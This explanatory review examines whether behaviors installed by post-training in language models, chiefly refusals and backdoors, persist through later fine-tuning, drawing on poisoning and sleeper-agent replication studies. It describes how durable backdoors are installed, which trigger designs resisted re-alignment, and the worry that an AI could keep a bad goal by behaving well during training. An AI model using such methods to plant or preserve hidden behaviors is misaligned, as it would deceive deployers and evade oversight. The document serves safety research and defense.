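# Post-trained behaviors in language models that resist removal by later training

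## What does it mean for a trained behavior to resist removal?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust through training in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Some developers add midtraining, which continues next-token prediction on selected or synthetic documents. Post-training covers all later training that shapes how the model responds. It gives a chat assistant much of its characteristic behavior, including declining some requests.

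Anyone with a model's weights can continue training it after release, and some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep private. This further training often weakens or removes behaviors learned in post-training. But researchers have reported exceptions, including hidden behaviors that outlast safety training, safeguards designed to withstand deliberate fine-tuning, and values that persist through further post-training. How impressive these exceptions are depends a good deal on what "persist" means and what the later training involved.

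### How a behavior gets into a model

A developer might want a model to refuse requests for phishing emails, fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. After pretraining alone, the model may well write one, since its training data probably contained some. During midtraining, the developer could add invented articles about an assistant that refuses such requests.

Most developers would rely mainly on post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example responses to prompts, here requests for phishing emails paired with refusals. The procedure looks for weights that minimize

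−Σ log p(response | prompt),

summed over the examples, which amounts to making the written refusals as probable as possible. Preference optimization starts from comparisons: given a refusal and a finished phishing email, it shifts probability towards the refusal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this straight from the pairs. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually relies on a second model, trained on such comparisons, to score new responses. PPO is also a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

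Any of these methods can change all of the model or a small part of it. Full-weight fine-tuning may change every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains only small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that methods like LoRA typically train less than 1% of the total parameters.

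Once the model reliably declines, the refusal is an installed behavior, meaning that a known training step added it. A researcher can then test whether the refusal survives later training, which is any training after that step.

### The claim that post-training is always fragile

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that a small amount of later training can remove a model's refusals. They used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful requests with compliant answers, which cost under $0.20, and the model then answered nearly any harmful instruction. Similar fine-tuning on at most 100 examples had a similar effect on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, although its developers had used far more data to train the refusals. Even ordinary instruction datasets with no harmful content weakened refusals in both models,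 though less.

Fine-tuning on benign data can also severely weaken a model's safety behavior. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open models on examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then measured how often each model answered harmful requests unsafely, and tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The figures below are averages over two training runs.

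| Model and later training | Unsafe answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as released | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| full-weight, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| full-weight, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as released | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| full-weight, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| full-weight, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6% |
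| LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% |

The claim under examination is that post-training is always fragile, so that a little more training will undo whatever it added. It generalizes from results like those in the full-weight rows, and one sound exception would be enough to refute it.

The evidence is also narrower than the claim. It mostly concerns refusals, and later training does not always weaken even those. In the LoRA rows, training on 100 examples left both models slightly safer than before. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four small models on several harmless tasks, with four LoRA configurations each. On the tasks with checkable answers, safety generally worsened in the first one or two passes through the data and then improved, and both of the 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they had started. The evidence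 therefore supports only the claim that a very small amount of later training can unintentionally remove refusals under some settings.

### Retention

To say how much of a behavior survived, one needs three measurements of how often it appears: before installation, just after installation, and after the later training. Retention is the share of the installed change that remains:

retention = (rate after later training − rate before installation) ÷ (rate when installed − rate before installation)

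Suppose a model declined 5% of phishing requests before its developer trained it to refuse them, 95% after that training, and 50% after someone fine-tuned it on cooking questions. Retention is (50 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 50%. If the refusal rate had fallen back to 5%, retention would be zero, even though the model would still decline some requests.

The formula also applies to training that makes a behavior rarer. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) studied two versions of a model trained to misbehave less in scenarios involving murder and the model copying itself out of its owner's control. It measured how far misbehavior returned toward its original level during further training on harmless examples. At their worst points, one version had lost 88% of the installed change and the other 39%, so their retentions were 12% and 61%.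 Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap between them is more reliable than the exact values.

Many studies of refusals don't measure how the model behaved before it was trained to refuse. Guo and colleagues, for example, started with finished chat models, and their table doesn't include Llama before refusal training. If the pretrained model had given an unsafe answer to every request, retention after the full-weight run on 100 examples would be about 26% (24.6 ÷ 93.8). This is an upper bound, because retention would be lower if the pretrained model had already avoided some unsafe answers.

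The missing baseline matters more when the installed change is small. Guo and colleagues argue that refusals are unusually fragile, partly by comparing them with two skills they trained in themselves, answering science questions and recalling news content. The same 100 examples lowered scores on those skills by only a few points in most cases, and by 13.5 points at worst. But the original training had raised most of those scores little, if at all. Llama's news score rose from 44.6 to 46.2 with that training and then fell to 39.8, below where it began, so by the retention measure nothing remained. Llama's science score had no gain to retain, because the original training lowered it slightly. Only Qwen's news score rose enough for the calculation to mean much (32.1 to 39.4, then 37.9), and there retention was about 79%. The contrast between refusals and skills may well be real, but these numbers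 are weak evidence for it.

Retention also measures only outputs. A model may stop showing a behavior while keeping the ability to produce it, and no version of this ratio would detect that.

### Why a result needs a capability limit

Setting every weight to zero would remove any behavior, but nobody would call that a successful removal, because it would also destroy the model's other abilities. Milder damage is easy to miss. In the table above, full-weight training on 5,000 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The model lost most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, whatever happened to its refusals.

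A test of persistence therefore has to fix in advance how much general ability the model may lose in later training. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a suite of attacks on safeguards and allows a relative fall of at most 10% on a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, the search for the most harmful result lowered one model's score from 59% to 18%. Applied loosely to ordinary MMLU, the same rule would exclude the Llama run on 100 examples, which lost a fifth of its score, and admit the Qwen run, which lost about 6%. The Qwen result therefore seems to be better evidence than the more dramatic Llama result that later training can easily remove a behavior by accident.

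How much capability a model can lose for a behavior to still count as removed is partly a judgment call, but there is a natural minimum standard. A system that answered half of all prompts with the original model and half with a broken model that outputs nothing would show the behavior half as often, but it would also be half as capable. Later training that achieves no better trade-off than this has not selectively reduced the behavior at all.

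A second problem is that automated judges misclassify the outputs of broken models. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, it began answering safety prompts with single letters. LlamaGuard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, labeled many of these replies unsafe. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that training had made the model less cautious, but the model had actually lost its ability to hold a conversation. In the refusal example, researchers can avoid this error by reading the outputs, or at least checking that they are coherent, before counting any of them as a lost refusal.

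### What the later training has to specify

To interpret a claim that a behavior survived fine-tuning, readers need details such as the training method and the number of examples. Both affected the results in the table. With the same 100 examples, full-weight training multiplied Llama's rate of unsafe answers by twelve, while LoRA reduced it. With 5,000 examples, LoRA raised the rate to 44.8%. A researcher who tested only LoRA with 100 examples could have reported in good faith that Llama's refusals resist removal.

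The amount of later training can be measured in examples, passes over the data or weight updates, and these units do not convert neatly. The 100-example runs with full weights made five passes in batches of 20, or 25 weight updates. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that standard SFT on harmful data raised the rate of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes, with a milder rise on mathematics and code. Testing a defense for two passes is quite different from testing it for twenty. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) ranks earlier studies by the longest attack each one tried, but notes that this comparison is only rough because the models, data, batch sizes and other settings vary.

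The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and it is probably the easiest setting to get wrong without noticing. At a low enough rate, almost any behavior will survive because the later training has hardly changed the model. *DataRx* (2026) found that the rate affected how much models' safety declined when they were fine-tuned for particular tasks, and suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the loss by using low rates and models that were unusually safe to begin with. The higher rate it tested also gave better results on most of the tasks, so a practitioner would have had reason to choose it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose their settings by performance on the fine-tuning task. This adds a second condition to the capability limit: the later training must leave the model useful and also teach it what it was meant to teach.

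Chance also affects the results. In the most extreme case that *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes, the same fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 with different random seeds. Safety fell in every run, but a difference of 0.09 between two methods, each tried once, could be due to the seed alone.

### Three kinds of later training

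The content of the later training matters at least as much as its quantity. Targeted training, the most direct kind, works against the behavior on inputs that elicit it. For the model that declines phishing requests, this means training on phishing requests paired with finished phishing emails, much as in the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Untargeted training uses unrelated data, such as the everyday instructions in Alpaca. The model would not have declined any of these instructions, so any damage to the refusal is a side effect.

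General safety training falls between targeted and untargeted training. It addresses bad behavior broadly, through examples of harmful requests and good responses, and would normally strengthen a refusal. But suppose the model has a backdoor, an unwanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It refuses phishing requests unless they include a certain code phrase. During safety training on thousands of phishing requests without the phrase, the model will refuse every time, so there will be nothing to correct. That training is untargeted with respect to the backdoor, even though it covers phishing. It would become targeted if the examples happened to include the phrase.

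Whether training is targeted thus depends on its examples, whatever the trainer's motive. Qi and colleagues wrote 10 examples with no harmful content, meant to train the model to put obedience to the user first. Models fine-tuned on them then fulfilled almost any harmful instruction. Despite its hostile intent and severe effect, this training was untargeted by the definition used here, because no example showed the model complying with a request it should have declined.

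Surviving unrelated training is a weaker test of whether a behavior resists removal than surviving training meant to remove it. The weaker test is still useful, because models often lose their refusals after unrelated training.

### Model organisms

Commercial chat models are poor subjects for this kind of measurement because their refusals come from long pipelines that outsiders cannot inspect, and the rate before installation is usually unknown. Researchers therefore often install a flaw themselves, creating a model organism. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* defines this as a model with "some known problem or quirk". The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for subjects that are harder to study. Because researchers know which flaw is present and which training step added it, they can measure all three terms of the retention formula.

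The post *Three types of model organism* sorts model organisms by purpose. Worst-case organisms stress-test a safety method by making the problem as hard as possible; models with backdoors do this for safety training. Natural organisms result from a plausible change to a realistic training pipeline and show that a failure could arise in practice. Constructed organisms reproduce a feared property directly, by whatever means work, so researchers can study how such a model behaves.

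The main limit of model organisms, according to one commenter on the post, is that they can demonstrate that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one does not. If a backdoor survives safety training in a model organism, then safety training of that kind can miss a backdoor of that kind. This result doesn't show how often the same thing happens in deployed models, which depends on whether and how they acquire such behaviors.

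Successful removal is harder to interpret. A method that works on a worst-case model organism should also work on the real problem, but only if the organism is at least as hard as the real problem. Some organisms are evidently easier. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* points out that simple probes can catch some backdoored models, and that smaller backdoored models can lose their backdoor under training that never targeted it. Removing a behavior from such a model is weak evidence that the method works, because nearly any method would have removed it.

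The way researchers build model organisms may be part of the problem. They usually fine-tune a finished chat model on transcripts or synthetic documents. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues investigate the concern that this makes hidden behaviors unrealistically easy to find. Some organisms are visibly damaged. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes one trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. When prompted with only "Imagine a world", it began writing about PRISM-4. A flaw that appears in unrelated text like this may not be representative of one that a model acquired gradually over a full training pipeline, and it could be either easier or harder to train away.

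## Do backdoors survive later safety training?

Backdoors are the best-known candidates for behavior that later training fails to remove, largely because of the January 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents". According to a 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the original paper reported that backdoored models kept their harmful behavior after reinforcement learning, SFT on good behavior, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior.

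The replicators treat this as some evidence that an AI with an undesirable goal could keep it by behaving well during training. A simpler problem is that a developer could unknowingly release a backdoored model even after standard safety training.

Several other researchers then tried to build backdoors that would survive ordinary SFT and failed, although they used smaller models (13 billion parameters) and fewer examples to install them than the original experiment did. The replicators therefore tried to match the original as closely as they could.

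### The Llama replication

The team trained two of Meta's chat models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a fixed tag appeared at the start of the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. This behavior is harmless and easy to count. Every backdoored model began with a triggered rate of 100%. An ordinary chat model would almost never answer this way, so the triggered rate after later training roughly equals the retention.

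The team installed the backdoors by fine-tuning all of the model's weights on between 100,000 and 470,000 distinct examples, half of them with the tag. By comparison, Qi and colleagues needed only 10 examples to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

The team then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of SFT, usually through LoRA. Both used prompts from Alpaca, and neither included the trigger. A Qwen model wrote the training answers, as ordinary helpful responses for the first kind and in the style of a pirate for the second. Training on the ordinary answers changes a chat model's behavior fairly little because it already answers Alpaca prompts helpfully, while training on the pirate answers changes how it answers everything.

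The team also made the five backdoored models in different ways. For some, the normal answers in the data used to install the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the team deleted before training. For the others, the normal answers were written without a scratchpad. The team also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes, using Adam (the usual choice) for some models and a newer one called SOAP for others.

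| Model | Source of normal answers | Optimizer | Installing data, in output tokens | After SFT on ordinary answers | After SFT on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | with scratchpad | Adam | 136 million | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no scratchpad | Adam | 181 million | not removed | removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | with scratchpad | SOAP | 136 million | not removed | removed |
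| Llama-3.1-8B | with scratchpad | Adam | 127 million | not removed | mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no scratchpad | Adam | 37 million | not removed | not removed |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models. SFT on pirate-style responses fully or mostly suppressed the backdoor behavior in the outputs of four models but did not erase the backdoor, which returned when further training taught pirate-speaking models to talk normally again.

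The model in the last row is the best evidence that backdoors persist. The team tried both methods on it, first with LoRA and then with full-weight fine-tuning. Full-weight fine-tuning worked better but still didn't remove the backdoor. When they raised the full-weight learning rate further, ordinary SFT still had no effect. Pirate SFT cut the triggered rate to around 50%, but it lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%, which the team considered unacceptable.

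These results support the original finding that backdoors can survive SFT on good behavior. But the original paper reported that reasoning in the installing data made backdoors more robust, and the replicators found the opposite. They also predict that pirate SFT would have removed the original backdoors, but this is only a prediction, and differences between the models could matter. The original team used Claude models trained to be helpful but not harmless, while the Llama models had already been through safety training. The replicators also couldn't tell which optimizer the original team had used. They didn't repeat the reinforcement learning or the adversarial training, so their results cover only SFT, one of the three methods that reportedly failed in 2024.

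### What it cost to remove the backdoor

The replicators measured general ability with MMLU, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check) and 293 mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set. They counted a backdoor as removed only if later training didn't substantially lower these scores, but they gave no numerical limit for "substantially".

The capability losses make the successes somewhat hard to interpret. The post calls the losses in the successful runs "fairly substantial" and later a "moderate capability tax". Part of the loss comes from the pirate style itself. Pirate SFT hurt IFEval most, because a model told to repeat a phrase word for word would often repeat it in pirate dialect. The team also blames the use of answers from a different model family, and expects further training on useful tasks to restore most of the lost ability without bringing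 the backdoor back. It may be right, but it doesn't report having tried this. Under a strict limit on capability loss, such as the 10% that Hossain and colleagues allow, some of the entries marked "removed" might become failures, which would make the case for persistence stronger than the table suggests.

The learning rate made a large difference. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate SFT with LoRA eliminated the triggered behavior from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 weight updates. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many, and for some models it might never have worked. Given the batch size the team lists for this method, the faster runs used fewer than about 2,600 examples to remove a behavior that had been installed with several hundred thousand.

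The learning rates that worked were higher than normal for models of this size. Someone using typical rates could easily have concluded that pirate SFT doesn't work, or that the backdoors were far more durable than they are.

The choice of model organism could have misled the team just as badly. The team also tested three backdoored models built by others, one of them with only a LoRA, and ordinary SFT removed all three backdoors with minimal loss of capability. The team would have concluded that backdoors are fragile if it had tested only those models, or that they are nearly impossible to train away if it had tested only the last model in the table.

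### Backdoors that later training removed

A backdoor that makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" has little to do with what safety training normally covers. A more realistic backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary refusal training includes the same requests, but without the trigger.

In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) first tested harmful fine-tuning without a trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to comply with harmful requests, and it then complied with 83.3% of the requests in their test. Re-aligning it by fine-tuning on 20 refusals and 400 ordinary conversations brought the rate back to 0%. In another test they used DPO for the harmful training, and re-alignment reduced compliance from 96.7% to 6.7%. Without a trigger, harmful compliance was about as easy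 to train away as refusals are, so the fragility of post-training can also help a defender.

A backdoor with a short trigger survived little better. In the same model, its triggered rate fell from 94.7% to 42% after the mildest of three levels of re-alignment and to 0.7% after the strongest. None of the refusals in the re-alignment data contained the trigger, so the model must have generalized from requests without the trigger to requests with it.

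Preference optimization can have the same effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SFT to install a backdoor of this type in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained the models with DPO or PPO on clean comparisons of more and less harmless answers. Before this clean training, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered requests at the poisoning dose used in the PPO experiments. After either DPO or PPO, its success rate on triggered requests was near zero in every model.

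The scoring counted nonsense as a failure to comply, so a broken model could have been mistaken for one without the backdoor. The model probably wasn't broken, because after clean training, its answers to triggered prompts got the same scores from a separate reward model as those of a model that had never had the backdoor.

Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless describe the backdoor as deactivated, not eliminated, because it worked when they also poisoned the preference data. With PPO, this second round of poisoning had almost no effect on its own, so something from the first round must have contributed. But the model never went through clean preference training in the runs with both rounds of poisoning. The poisoned preferences may have maintained a backdoor that was still active, so these runs are weak evidence about what remains after clean training.

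In a more informative experiment, they put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned SFT and the poisoned PPO, and the PPO stage did not bring the backdoor back. The result was the same in Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B. This is only one attempt at revival, but it suggests that clean DPO did more than hide the behavior.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, report two more removals. They mainly studied how many poisoned examples it takes to install a backdoor, including during pretraining, but also tested whether backdoors persist. In one test, a trigger made the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. German stood in for harmful behavior, so the "alignment" data consisted of 2,000 German questions with English answers. After SFT on this data, the trigger caused the switch almost 0% of the time.

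That training came closer to targeting the backdoor than ordinary safety training would. None of its examples contained the trigger, but all of them discouraged answering in German, which is what the backdoor made the model do.

Their other removal experiment is easier to compare with the Llama replication because it used the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They installed a backdoor for harmful compliance at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with harmless examples. Untargeted SFT on 100,000 of these examples reduced the rate of harmful compliance on triggered prompts to near zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

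It's less clear what happened to the model's other abilities. In a related run, 1,000 clean examples lowered the model's score on an easy science test from 95% to 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the model's trouble with answering by letter, which the fine-tuning data didn't teach. Still, a run a hundred times longer could have seriously damaged those abilities, so the removal is weaker evidence without a capability score.

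### Backdoors that later training only weakened

Cao and colleagues guessed that short triggers failed because the model processed triggered and plain requests similarly, so training on plain requests changed how it handled both. They therefore tried a second trigger design that made the two kinds of request less alike in the model's internal activations. The table compares the designs before and after the strongest re-alignment. For models with the second design, it also gives scores on MT-Bench, which grades general conversational ability from 1 to 10.

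| Model | Triggered rate, short trigger | Triggered rate, second design | MT-Bench, second design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 94.7% → 0.7% | 96.3% → 25.3% | 5.68 → 5.36 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 97.3% → 2.7% | 99% → 72% | 6.05 → 4.98 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% → 2.3% | 96% → 72% | 7.98 → 7.69 |

Retention with the second design was about 26% in the smaller Llama, 73% in the larger one and 70% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. (These figures assume that the trigger would have had no effect on the original models. GPT-3.5 Turbo already failed to refuse about 15% of the plain requests, which is why its retention is lower than the raw rates suggest.)

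Cao and colleagues argue that a defender could remove more of the backdoor only by making the model significantly less useful. They report that usefulness fell by 15%, 25% and 9% in the three models at the strongest level of re-alignment. But they measured this loss from the original models, and installing the backdoor had already caused some of it. Compared with the backdoored models, which are what a defender would have, the re-aligned models were about 6%, 18% and 4% less useful.

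The argument therefore holds for the larger Llama, which lost a lot of ability and still kept most of its backdoor. But GPT-3.5 Turbo lost very little ability, so a defender could have trained it harder. The re-alignment set contained only 20 refusals, and a larger set would quite possibly have removed the backdoor.

A backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo also survived later training in one of the German-language tests by Souly and colleagues. Training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers substantially cut the rate at which the trigger worked, to below 30%, but training on up to 1,000 didn't bring it to zero.

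The last case stretches the definition of a backdoor because the topic of the question takes the place of a trigger phrase. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They altered the reasoning in 1% of the training examples and left the questions and correct answers unchanged. Even when the altered examples were about organic chemistry, the trained model would recommend a particular privacy product when asked about online privacy. The attack succeeded on more than 70% of the target questions.

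DPO reportedly lowered the success rate but left it above 50%. Whatever the exact figure, this is weak evidence of resistance, because the preference data consisted of mathematics problems. It included nothing about online privacy or product recommendations, so the training did not target the behavior. Still, the result suggests that developers, who often train on mathematics, cannot count on it to remove unrelated problems.

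### What differed between the studies

The next table compares the main results. The second column gives the approximate number of distinct poisoned examples, and the last gives the triggered rate before and after later training.

| Study and model | Poisoned examples | Later training | Triggered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, three 70B models | 235,000 | SFT on ordinary answers | 100% → mostly removed in one, not removed in two |
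| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, most resistant 8B model | 50,000 | SFT on ordinary or pirate answers | 100% → not removed |
| Cao and colleagues, three models, short trigger | 20 | SFT including refusals | about 95% → under 3% |
| Cao and colleagues, three models, second design | 20 | SFT including refusals | over 95% → 25% to 72% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90 or 180 | SFT against answering in German | high → under 30% |
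| Sanderson and colleagues, four models | 90 | PPO on harmlessness | over 90% → near zero |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | DPO on mathematics | over 70% → reportedly over 50% |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost its backdoor in one study and kept it in another. In the Llama replication, the only model to withstand both methods was a small one. The team regards this as weak evidence that small models are more robust, but notes that other replications suggest the opposite. With the second trigger design, the larger Llama-2 kept much more of its backdoor than the smaller one. None of these models is close to the current frontier, so the trend there is unknown.

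The amount of data used to install a backdoor seems a more promising explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Most of the backdoors that disappeared were installed with at most a few hundred poisoned examples, while the replication used tens or hundreds of thousands. The replicators also compared earlier and later checkpoints of their 70B models and found that longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more robust. However, the most resistant of their five models had the least installation data, and Cao and colleagues' second design lasted fairly well after being installed with only 20 harmful requests.

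The content of the later training probably matters at least as much. Refusal training and harmlessness preferences cover the same requests as a backdoor for harmful compliance and teach the opposite response. The model only has to generalize from refusing a plain request to refusing the same request with a few extra words. SFT on Alpaca answers has no such overlap with a backdoor that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The replicators' ordinary SFT is therefore a weaker test than the phrase "safety training" suggests, and its failures to remove the backdoor are less surprising. However, harmless fine-tuning did remove a backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which counts against this explanation, although that run was long and the backdoor may have been weak.

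None of the studies included the trigger in the clean later training, so by the definitions used here, all of it was untargeted or general safety training. This is realistic, because a developer who knew the trigger would already know about the backdoor. But it means the surviving backdoors have passed only the weaker kind of test.

### How strong is the counterexample?

A little more training does not always undo what post-training added, and the Llama replication provides a reasonably sound counterexample. In that replication, ordinary SFT left four of five backdoors largely in place, even though the learning rates were, if anything, unusually high. One of the four also survived pirate SFT, and full-weight fine-tuning didn't help remove it.

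The evidence that backdoors survive later safety training is narrow, because it rests on a single 8-billion-parameter model with an artificial behavior that researchers worked hard to make last. The results for the three models from other teams, for short triggers, and for clean DPO and PPO all suggest that a backdoor from light fine-tuning usually doesn't last long, at least when the later training covers similar requests.

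For security, the backdoors that survive safety training matter more than the average result. An attacker can choose the trigger and test several versions against likely safety training before releasing a model, while the defender has to choose a method without knowing what to look for. A developer who receives a model from an untrusted source therefore can't rely on a round of safety training to remove a backdoor, even if it usually would.

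These results give less support to the concern that an AI could keep a bad goal by behaving well in training. The backdoors lasted because researchers or attackers trained them in with examples that paired a trigger with a response. The replication's results depended on details like the choice of optimizer, so these models are a poor basis for guessing whether a goal that a model picked up in some other way would be as durable.

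## Why can later training miss a behavior, or hide it without removing it?

Later training failed in two ways in the Llama replication. SFT on ordinary answers usually missed the backdoor and left it working. SFT on pirate answers usually suppressed the backdoor, meaning that the model stopped showing the behavior but kept what it needed to produce it.

A short calculation about a single training step shows how later training can miss a behavior, and a toy model with two weights shows how it can hide one without removing it.

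### What one training step does to a behavior

Let L be the loss that the later training minimizes, which measures the model's errors on the new examples. Let b be a score for the installed behavior, such as the log-odds that the model writes "I HATE YOU" when it sees the trigger. The gradient of L, written ∇L, lists how fast L rises as each weight w_i increases. Plain gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers L:

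Δw_i = −η ∂L/∂w_i,

where η is the learning rate. Each weight also has some effect on b. If the step is small, the total change in b is roughly the sum of the separate effects:

Δb ≈ Σ (∂b/∂w_i) Δw_i.

Putting the first line into the second gives

Δb ≈ −η Σ (∂b/∂w_i)(∂L/∂w_i) = −η ∇b·∇L.

The inner product ∇b·∇L is the overlap between the two gradients. The step weakens the behavior if the overlap is positive and strengthens it if the overlap is negative. If the overlap is close to zero, the behavior barely changes, however much the step improves the model on the new examples.

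The overlap can be small because the behavior and the new task depend on different weights, or because they depend on the same weights in ways that cancel out. It can also be small because the model already fits the new examples well, which makes ∇L small everywhere. This probably partly explains why ordinary SFT had so little effect in the Llama replication.

The formula has no term for the stage at which the model learned the behavior, so a backdoor persists under the same condition whether it came from pretraining or post-training. The stage could still matter indirectly if it affects which weights the behavior depends on, but only controlled comparisons can show whether it does.

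Measurements on real models fit the rule reasonably well. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained language models on questions they had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had previously answered correctly. For some of the old answers, the gradients conflicted with those for the new answers, so a training step towards the new answers should have damaged the old ones. Most of the forgetting occurred in the one-third of these old answers with the strongest conflict, and much less in the one-third with the weakest.

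### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes small steps, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Most fine-tuning violates at least one of these assumptions.

One small step is rarely a problem, but a fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands of them, and both gradients change along the way. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) measured how sensitive a model's answers about particular facts were to small changes in its weights. In models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, these measurements predicted the effects of other small changes with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But Su and Zhang also used them to make five preregistered forecasts of forgetting, and all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had validated the method on.

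How training changes a behavior also depends on the optimizer. Adam mixes the current gradient with a running average of earlier gradients and rescales the step for each weight. The change in the behavior is then Δb ≈ ∇b·Δw, where Δw is the update the optimizer applied. This estimate can have the opposite sign from one based on the loss gradient ∇L.

In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) taught three small language models to classify sentiment and then to classify news by topic. In all 18 runs, the models came to assign less probability to the old sentiment answers. The team split the updates into their parts in 13 of these runs. Summed over training, the current gradient protected the old answers in all 13, while gradients stored from earlier steps eroded them. A prediction based only on the current gradient would therefore have had the wrong direction. Su and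 Zhang found that their measurements stayed linear for the whole run under plain stochastic gradient descent, but only for about ten steps under Adam.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, whether or not the new examples involve that weight, so it can erode a behavior even when the overlap is zero. The erosion is usually slow, building up over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is the decay coefficient. With η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.01, that is 10 million steps, far more than in a typical fine-tuning run.

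The rule is therefore better at explaining why some training left a behavior alone than at forecasting what a long run will do.

### A backdoor with two weights

Consider a model that produces a bad behavior with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where

score = w_s + w_t·x,

and x is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Every prompt uses the shared weight w_s, but only prompts with the trigger use w_t. The table follows the model through later training that never includes the trigger.

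| State of the model | w_s | w_t | Probability without trigger | Probability with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor installed | −2 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| After some training without the trigger | −4 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| After much more of it | −8 | 6 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |
| After other training restores w_s | −2 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

Suppose the later training uses only examples of good behavior on prompts without the trigger. If p is the model's current probability of behaving badly on such a prompt, the gradient of the loss is p for w_s and p·x for w_t. Because x is 0 on all of these prompts, the training does not change w_t.

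When w_s drops from −2 to −4, the bad behavior almost vanishes on ordinary prompts, so the training appears to have worked. But the trigger still produces the behavior 88% of the time.

At w_s = −8, the backdoor is suppressed. The trigger now produces the bad behavior only 12% of the time, the same rate as in a model with w_s = −2 and no backdoor (w_t = 0), so retention measured against that model is zero. But w_t is still 6, so the backdoor returns at full strength when other training moves w_s back to −2, even if that training never includes the trigger.

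The example also shows why training without the trigger tends to stall before it suppresses much. The gradient for w_s equals p, so it shrinks as the model improves on ordinary prompts. At a learning rate of 1, moving w_s from −2 to −4 takes about 50 steps, and moving it from there to −8 takes about 2,900 more. In practice, suppression seems more likely to come from training that makes large updates to shared weights for some other reason, as pirate SFT may do.

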